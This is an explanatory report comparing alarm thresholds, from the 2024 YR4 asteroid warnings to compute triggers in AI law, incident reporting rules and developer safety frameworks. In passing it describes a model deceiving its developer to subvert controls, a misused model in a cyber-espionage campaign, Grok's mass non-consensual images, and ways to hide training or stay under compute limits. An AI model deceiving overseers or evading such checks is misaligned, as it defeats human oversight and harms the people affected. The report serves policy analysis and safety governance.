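The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). IAWN estimated the probability at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and said an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. It added that the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would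 more likely fall back below 1%. The UN's space office forwarded the warning to all 193 member states on 30 January.

The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 3.1% on 18 February. The Weather Network's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 now poses no significant threat to Earth* (2025) reports that it fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.27% the day after. On 24 February, IAWN announced that it had fallen to 0.004%.

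According to IAWN (2025), the network decided on 4 February that it would issue another notice if the probability rose above 10%, if it fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to observe, around April. The notice for a fall below 1% was the all-clear, which therefore had no separate stand-down level. Instead, IAWN waited to see whether the fall would last. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) says that the probability was below 1% as of 21 February and that the network kept observing to confirm the drop. NASA's simulations had also shown that another rise was unlikely.

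### What the planning group declined to do

The asteroid also met the conditions for mission planning. Its impact probability was above 1%, the possible impact was less than eight years away, and its absolute magnitude (H) of about 23.9 was much brighter than the cut-off of 26. However, its estimated size ranged from below 50 metres to well above that.

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) met on 31 January and decided that it was too early for immediate action. On 5 February, when the impact probability was 1.6%, it said that recommending specific missions was premature and postponed the question until late April or early May, unless the threat increased before then. Both statements appear on the group's website. Borzych notes that the thresholds are guidance and do not oblige anyone to act.

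There was a good case for waiting until April to start planning. Telescopes would keep improving the estimate until then at little cost, and the result would probably show whether planning was needed. NASA reasoned that the delay would lose little time.

But the delay could have mattered if the asteroid had remained a threat. A NASA team later calculated that a spacecraft would ideally have launched in December 2025 to reach the asteroid in February 2027, well before its next pass by Earth in 2028. Starting in May instead of February would have used up nearly a third of the time before that launch. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that such a mission cannot currently be built that quickly. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, asteroid scientist Patrick Michel said that deflecting or destroying the asteroid was "not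 infeasible" but would have left no room for error.

SMPAG was therefore right not to recommend a mission in February, but this does not justify postponing the studies, which are cheap. Several teams, including teams at NASA and Japan's space agency, examined possible missions informally anyway. In exercises, planners had usually started this work even earlier, at impact probabilities below 1%. Borzych concludes that this was premature and that future exercises should more closely match what happened in practice.

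### Why the probability climbs before it collapses

Uncertainty in an asteroid's estimated position grows over the years, mostly along the asteroid's path. Its possible positions on the day of a potential impact therefore form a long, thin strip. If the strip is 100 times as long as Earth is wide, Earth lies within it, and all positions are equally likely, then the probability of impact is 1%, because Earth covers 1% of the strip.

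New observations rule out part of the strip. Suppose they shorten it by a tenth. There is a 90% chance that Earth is still inside, in which case it covers one-ninetieth of the strip and the probability rises to 1.11%. There is a 10% chance that Earth is now outside, and the probability drops to zero. The average of the two results is still 1%:

0.9 × 1.11% + 0.1 × 0% = 1%

Most new observations will therefore raise the estimate slightly, and a few will rule out an impact. The table follows 1,000 asteroids that each start with a 1% impact probability. It leaves out cases where the end of the strip crosses Earth.

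| Length of the strip, in Earth widths | Probability of impact if Earth is still inside | Asteroids for which Earth is still inside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2% | 500 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 320 |
| 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

Nearly a third of these asteroids reach 3.1%, as 2024 YR4 did, but only 10 hit Earth. An asteroid whose impact probability has climbed to 3.1% is no more likely to hit than one that astronomers put at 3.1% from the start, although people naturally expect a probability that has tripled in three weeks to keep rising.

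Earth's gravity would have pulled in some near misses, which made the target about 16,700 kilometres wide, roughly 30% wider than the planet. In this simple model, a probability of 1% corresponds to a strip 1.7 million kilometres long, more than four times the distance to the Moon. At 3.1%, the strip is about 540,000 kilometres long. Real strips are densest in the middle and thin out towards the ends, so the estimate for 2024 YR4 collapsed over several days as Earth moved into the thin part.

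The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 also rose and then fell. It increased from 1.7% in late February 2025 to 4.3% in June, when the asteroid was too faint for further observations. It stayed near that level until the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. The probability then dropped to zero, according to IAWN's *International Asteroid Warning Network*.

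### Alarms that are false by design

If astronomers' estimates are well calibrated, one in every 100 asteroids with a 1% impact probability will hit Earth, so 99 out of 100 warnings issued at exactly 1% will be false alarms. If many more of these asteroids hit over the centuries, the estimates will have been too low.

The table also shows that at most one in ten of the asteroids that set off a warning at 1% will go on to reach 10%, the level for planning on the ground. Authorities therefore save this more disruptive response for a much smaller group of asteroids, though nine out of ten of those will still miss.

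This many false alarms are tolerable because a warning only informs governments and directs telescopes towards the asteroid. Sending messages and using telescopes costs far less than a hundredth of the damage from a destroyed city, so acting at a 1% chance of impact is justified under the cost formula. Evacuating a region at 1% would be much harder to justify, especially years in advance.

IAWN estimates that an object of this size reaches a 1% impact probability about once in 50 years. At that rate, one of these warnings would be followed by an impact once in 5,000 years on average. Warnings may soon become more frequent, because a new observatory in Chile and a NASA space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027 should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current instruments. Better tracking should also rule out many of the threats sooner.

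### How the public reacted

More than 100 news reports drew on NASA's staff or information, and reporters often asked why the probability kept changing. The agencies had tried to prepare people for these changes. In early February, Paul Chodas, the director of NASA's centre for calculating asteroid orbits, had said the probability would probably rise and then suddenly fall to zero (Michigan Public, 2025).

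Borzych judges most of the coverage accurate. But one newspaper redrew a map of the places at risk to include countries that were not on the original, and some smaller papers copied it. NASA avoided publishing a detailed map because a map of possible impact sites leaves out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would pass safely. The review studied news reports and official emails, so it provides little evidence of how worried people were or whether they would heed another warning.

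ESA and NASA also resolved differences between their figures before publishing them. Richard Moissl, ESA's head of planetary defence, thought this had made the message much clearer, according to notes from an October meeting (IAWN, 2025). Borzych found that coordinating the message delayed information by a few days at most. Such a delay is harmless when the possible impact is years away, but could be harmful when an asteroid is due within days.

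### What the agencies changed

The main problem was that the 1% warning came too late for some of the most useful observations. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close to Earth. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 only until about 29 December, a month before the warning. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, said that a successful observation might have kept the asteroid from becoming a concern. But Goldstone's staff would have needed a message by 28 December, when many were on holiday and the impact probability was around 0.05%.

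An alert at an impact probability of 0.05% would be false 1,999 times out of 2,000, but would require only a message and a few hours of radar time. NASA and IAWN have since tested automatic alerts to observers at level 1 of the Torino scale, a public scale of asteroid hazards from 0 to 10. These alerts in effect add an earlier stage with a response that takes little effort. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1. The agencies first tested the alerts in April 2025, with asteroid 2025 FA22.

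The formal criteria stayed the same. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists them as "Completed and applied". In February 2026, IAWN's steering committee decided that possible impacts on the Moon do not require formal alerts, although a threat to people there might. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) also records a suggestion that the next international exercise, in 2027, use an impact probability above 10% so that emergency services take part.

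### Why a direct estimate is possible

An asteroid moves mainly under gravity, which physicists understand very well. Warnings that come true are too rare to test the orbit calculations behind them, but astronomers can test those calculations by predicting where an asteroid will appear and then looking for it. Bank supervisors and epidemiologists have no equally reliable model of how a bank run or an epidemic will develop.

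Centres at NASA, ESA and NEODyS in Italy calculate impact probabilities separately, and IAWN waited until all three put the probability above 1%. Their figures can differ noticeably: shortly before that point they were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, and at the peak they were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) say in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* that the results nevertheless agreed closely, and that analysts worked to limit the influence of faulty observations. Like a reactor's several pressure sensors, separate centres protect against a mistake by any one of them, but they give less protection against bad data because all three use the same observations.

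Unlike bank managers and depositors, an asteroid does not react to the warning rule, so astronomers can publish both the probability and the alarm level without making either less reliable.

These advantages apply only to asteroids that someone has found. Nobody detected the Chelyabinsk asteroid in advance, and its explosion injured more than 1,500 people and damaged over 7,200 buildings. A lower alarm level would not have prevented that miss, because there was no estimated impact probability to compare with the level. Only better telescopes can make such misses less common.

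## AI law: training compute as the trigger for oversight

Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact because they understand gravity. Nobody has an equally good theory of what a new AI model will be able to do or how people will misuse it, so lawmakers have had to rely on a proxy. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

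### How developers train a model and count the operations

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The developer may then train the model further by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the successful attempts. After release, users run the finished model, which also takes computation but doesn't change the parameters.

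The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. A common estimate for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

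6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in European law, and training on another 2 trillion tokens would take the model past it. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only that fraction.

Outsiders can separately estimate a model's training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

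### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to budget for the chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares several possible variables by when each can first be measured. Tests of dangerous abilities need a finished or nearly finished model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. A regulator who wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training therefore needs a variable like compute.

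Compute is also easy to count, and large amounts are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well inspectors could find secret data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

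At the rate above, 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 chips would need eight years. A level of 10²⁵ is therefore fairly easy to police, but 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ in a month. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable across many tasks, so compute is a suitable trigger when lawmakers cannot list every danger in advance. A high compute threshold also spares small companies and universities, because reaching it is expensive. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros.

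### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act has a staged rule for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. At the lower stage, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, provided they can also generate language, images or video. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that Commission experts based the figure on eight example models trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

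The second level is in the law itself. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The law then classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including with deliberate attacks.

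The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model passes the level, and end only if the Commission tells the provider that it agrees. The provider therefore has to show that the model is safe enough to exempt, whereas at the Davis-Besse reactor the US nuclear regulator in effect demanded proof of danger before it would act.

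A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company can normally use up to 10²⁵ FLOP for further training, which equals the systemic-risk level, without becoming a provider.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

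The Commission must update the 10²⁵ level when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and can do so without a new law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the level among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025) records that legislators amended other parts of the Act in May 2026, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10²⁵.

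### American rules and the revenue condition

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main level ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers who passed it had to report to the federal government on their training, security and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the level was 10²³. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a further rule that required cloud companies to report clusters of chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough connections between them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

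Three states have since passed laws that combine compute with the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training of the model. Any developer of such a model must publish certain information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

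| Rule | Variable and level | Main response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | In force |
| US executive order | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published information and incident reports; a safety framework from large developers | In force |
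| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute and revenue | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The revenue condition protects small developers from paperwork they could not afford, but revenue is a poor sign of danger. The California report, published three months before SB 53 became law, warned against general measures of company size. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models with a small staff. A size test can also catch a large, established company that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this by requiring compute as well as revenue. It only partly solves the problem of small companies, because one with a very capable model still escapes the duty to publish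 a framework.

### Treaty proposals from 10²² to 10²⁷

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would go further and forbid some training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, name a level of training compute, and their lead authors are Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Prohibition above |
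|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah | – | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensing) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensing) | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the gap arises because monitoring is much less burdensome than a ban, so it is justified at a lower level. But the levels for prohibition alone differ by a factor of 1,000, so the proposals also differ in where they place the danger or how large a margin they leave. Scher's proposal would forbid models that the EU does not presume to be risky.

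A very low threshold is also harder to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips, the cluster size at which Scher's monitoring would begin, could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Inspectors could not find so few chips from outside, so the plan depends on tracking chips from the factory. This is feasible for new chips because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their components, but it is less help in locating chips already sold.

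### How closely does compute track ability?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues against compute thresholds on the grounds that better data, better training methods and new designs can all make a model more capable without more compute. One of its examples is that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere develops language models and had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but much of its evidence was public.

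This comparison exaggerates the problem because it counts parameters instead of operations. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the smaller Llama model on about 15 trillion. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. The better model was less than a twentieth of the size but used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in compute between models released less than a year apart is still large, and a fixed level does not adjust for it.

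Distillation is another way to reduce training compute. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to generate text or answers, then trains a smaller model, the student, on them. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because running a model requires two operations per parameter for each token. The student's total is therefore 34 times higher if the developer has to count the compute used to generate the text.

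The AI Act does include it in principle. Recital 111 of the Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) covers the computation used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model before release. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also include an annex on counting training compute. But the student in this example would still be below 10²⁵ FLOP, even though it may have gained much of its ability from a teacher far above that level.

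### Compute spent after training

A finished model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts and selects the best. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier (2025)* warns that the EU's compute threshold may miss the real source of such a model's abilities. The AI Act counts cumulative compute "used for training", and the compute used each time the finished model runs does not fit that wording well. Reinforcement learning before release is easier to include.

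*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests how large the gap could be. An ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model had to answer at once might take only 10²⁴ if it could reason at length or try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, but they fall on opposite sides of the EU's level. The paper lists three other ways to stay below a limit on training compute: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and enlarging an already trained model.

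Lawmakers could also try to count the compute spent on using a model. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and use takes two, so use has taken as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times its training tokens. In the example with 15 trillion training tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens. A popular model could pass that point by answering millions of simple questions, so the total would not measure its most dangerous ability. The compute spent on a single task would be a better variable, but a regulator would have to monitor individual uses, which would intrude on users' privacy.

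The compute used to run a model also weakens the link between the trigger and the party responsible. The company that trains a model knows how much training compute it used, but another party may later build the software that lets the model use tools, keep a memory and work for hours on one task. These additions need not change the model's training compute.

### Who checks the figures?

The rules rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari's paper on hardware finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking whether these reports are accurate or complete. An earlier New York City rule on automated hiring tools shows the danger of relying on companies in this way. Employers could decide whether the rule covered them, and the California report cites research that found little sign of compliance.

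Cloud companies already keep records of who rents which chips and for how long, so a regulator could compare those records with a developer's figures. This check would not cover a developer that has its own data centre or divides its training among several cloud companies. In cooperative conditions, software has recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. However, if only 1% of large computing jobs are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs, 84% of its alarms will be false. Nobody has shown how well it works when a developer disguises the job.

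Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but they need further research. One estimate in the hardware paper is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. Existing rules therefore work best for companies that want to comply. These companies face legal and commercial risks if they report falsely, and large chip purchases are difficult to keep secret.

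### Should the level rise or fall?

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* counts about 30 in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Some of these may fall outside the Act for other reasons, and the forecast may miss some models that the Act covers. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the paper forecasts a rise from 2 models to a median of 81 over the same period. Moving the EU's level to 10²⁶, as one group of researchers has recommended, would therefore roughly halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028, but that number would still be growing.

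The compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a compute level at the frontier in December 2023, when EU negotiators settled the Act, would be a sixty-fourth of the frontier three years later. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that definition, a model can lose its high-impact status because competitors have improved, so the compute threshold has to rise with the frontier.

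A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon does not become safer when a stronger model appears. If a compute threshold is meant to catch a fixed dangerous ability, it should fall over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that ability. If an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement halves every year, it will need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect treaty thresholds to fall over time, and warn that hidden training will become harder to detect as they do.

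Both sides of the argument about the EU's level can therefore be right about the trend they describe. Regulators who want to study the most advanced models should raise the level, or set it as a share of the largest training run so far. A relative level would keep the number of models manageable but, as with ranking nuclear plants, a model behind the leaders could still be dangerous. To prevent a particular kind of harm, regulators need a level that falls over time or a direct test of the relevant ability, such as the capability thresholds some AI developers have adopted.

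*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes a choice between compute thresholds above, at and below the frontier, which it put at 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2025. A threshold above the frontier exempts existing models and applies to new ones whose abilities are hard to predict. One at the frontier may already include dangerous models, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden many harmless models. Within a month, two public models were above the highest of the three thresholds, which shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

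### Compute as a first filter

Most researchers who defend compute levels no longer expect them to identify dangerous models by themselves. The California report concludes that, if governments use training compute at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* reaches the same view after surveying the debate. The cost formula also supports this view, because notification and tests cost little enough to make many false alarms acceptable.

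When a compute threshold is the first filter for deciding which models to test, later tests cannot find the dangerous models it misses. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and the threshold selects 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Good tests can clear the 42 false alarms, but the two dangerous models below the threshold are never tested. The value of a first filter therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models it misses, although most complaints from industry concern the harmless models it catches.

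The European Commission can cover some models that the compute threshold misses, because it may classify a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria, which include test results, autonomy, access to tools, the kind of data a model handles and the number of users. The law presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

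ESM3, a model for designing proteins, shows why this power might matter. Its developers used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's level. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk (2026)* argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because it works with biological data. The revoked US order would have covered ESM3 automatically, since its training compute was ten times the order's lower level for biological data. Setting a lower level for a dangerous subject is simpler than designation and gives earlier warning, but lawmakers have to identify the subject in advance.

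Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A company's safety practices, security and research affect all its models, including those it never releases, and under company-level rules it could not escape regulation by splitting one training run into several smaller ones. But lawmakers would still have to decide which companies to cover. A revenue threshold would miss new companies with large investments and few sales. Spending on AI research would be closer to the source of the risk, though regulators would have to define which spending counts and check the accounts.

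The state laws, which use both compute and revenue, do not cover a small, efficient model from a developer that has never passed the compute level. They are therefore better at limiting excessive burden than at catching dangerous models that a compute trigger would miss.

### Reportable incidents as a second trigger

Training compute triggers duties before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The same laws have a second trigger, the reportable incident. It comes later but is closer to the underlying harm, and it can reveal dangers that lawmakers did not foresee.

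The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives exact deadlines for a first report:

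| Event | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. A short deadline leaves more time to warn others but less time to find out what happened, so a brief first report followed by a fuller one is sensible.

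*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such definitions would cover the incidents that matter. It criticises both laws because their definitions are usually met only after somebody has been harmed. In California, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A developer may know about a theft at once but never learn what the thieves did with the model. The EU code's five-day deadline for breaches partly closes this gap for companies that have signed the code.

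California makes one clear exception by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, even if it has harmed nobody. International health law likewise requires a report of even a single smallpox case, because waiting for an epidemic would lose time that could be used to prevent one.

California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. These figures are easy to apply, but such high thresholds exclude harm that builds up from many small events. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI system that at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. European financial law already requires banks to add together computer failures that have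 the same cause.

### Eight criteria for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor applies them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, which calls for international coordination; alert, which calls for information or help; or discard.

| Criterion | What the assessor decides |
|---|---|
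| 1. AI causation | Whether AI helped cause the incident, and with what confidence |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's parameters, or loss of the developer's control |
| 4. Pattern | Whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, so that they belong together |
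| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and whether it was severe or catastrophic |
| 6. Spread across borders | Whether containing it requires several countries |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided disaster revealed a weakness elsewhere |

An incident generally has to cause severe harm and spread across borders to be escalated, but one that meets the third criterion is escalated even without confirmed harm. A near miss leads to an alert. No binding AI rule yet requires developers to report near misses, although aviation authorities have long investigated them.

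The researchers applied the criteria to ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude model triggered immediate escalation. An exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents led to an alert, because the damage was limited but could have been much worse. The assessors discarded the case of an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

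The test also exposed a weakness in the proposed criteria. The paper says that the Grok images became severe enough to escalate once they were grouped together, as did cases of psychological harm among chatbot users. But it also reports that neither group reached the required severity in any single category on the researchers' numerical scale, which had no way to add up moderate harms of different kinds. The result therefore depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the written rule, and other assessors might have discarded the same cases.

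A rule about incidents does not suit continuing harms. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure does not show that the chatbot caused those signs. If a regulator counted such cases as one incident, the alarm would stay on permanently, and if it ignored them, it might miss a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of such cases and raising the alarm when it changes sharply, much as banks monitor fraud. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, and an already harmful rate could become the accepted baseline.

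The California report recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that important reports are not lost among trivial ones, and widening it as evidence accumulates. This is a reasonable start if the list includes a few dangerous events that must be reported before anyone is hurt. The report also recommends letting users submit reports voluntarily. Developers can often see a stolen model or an attempt to evade their controls, while hospitals, businesses and the public are more likely to see the resulting harm.

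## AI developers' safety frameworks: dangerous capabilities as the trigger for safeguards

A developer can test a trained model for dangerous abilities and strengthen its safeguards if the results are worrying, before any incident is reported. Anthropic published the first policy built on this idea in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

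### How developers build a capability threshold

A developer starts with a threat, such as a small group releasing a dangerous virus, and asks which model ability would make it feasible. For the virus, that might be the ability to guide someone with ordinary scientific training through steps that now require a specialist. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route.

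A developer has to test indirectly whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because it can't ask volunteers to make one. It may give the model exam questions on laboratory methods. It may also ask novices to plan an attack on paper, some with the model's help and some without, and have experts mark the plans. The developer then decides which result counts as reaching the threshold and which safeguards it will apply, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

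A capability threshold therefore uses test results as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for risk. A model that answers every exam question may still be little help when an experiment fails. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, but it judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

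### Should the threshold be a level of risk instead?

A risk threshold is a direct limit on the severity and likelihood of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that AI developers should set such limits and use them to choose their capability thresholds. The developer would work out how a model could lead to harm, find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and identify safeguards that would bring the risk back within it. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

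An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack. Suppose also that 50 groups attempt one each year and that, without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If a model multiplies that chance by u, the yearly probability rises by about

50 × 0.00001 × (u − 1)

This reaches the limit of 0.1 percentage points when u is 3, so the capability threshold should be a tripling of a group's chance of success. If safeguards deny the model's help to 90% of the groups, u can rise to 21 before the risk passes the same limit.

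But if 500 groups attempt an attack each year instead of 50, the threshold without safeguards drops from 3 to 1.2. Nobody knows the true number, which is the main objection to risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a company whose plans depend on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much safety is worth paying for. For these reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

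Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems by leaving the acceptable risk unstated. A developer can then say it kept to its threshold without anyone knowing whether the remaining risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. A stated risk limit makes it harder for the developer to decide that a test result is acceptable after seeing it. It also lets the developer replace one safeguard with another that works equally well. These are good reasons to publish the risk calculation even when its inputs are guesses. Publishing it also lets outsiders challenge those guesses.

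### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July 2026. Google's framework is version 3.1, from April 2026. The table uses version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
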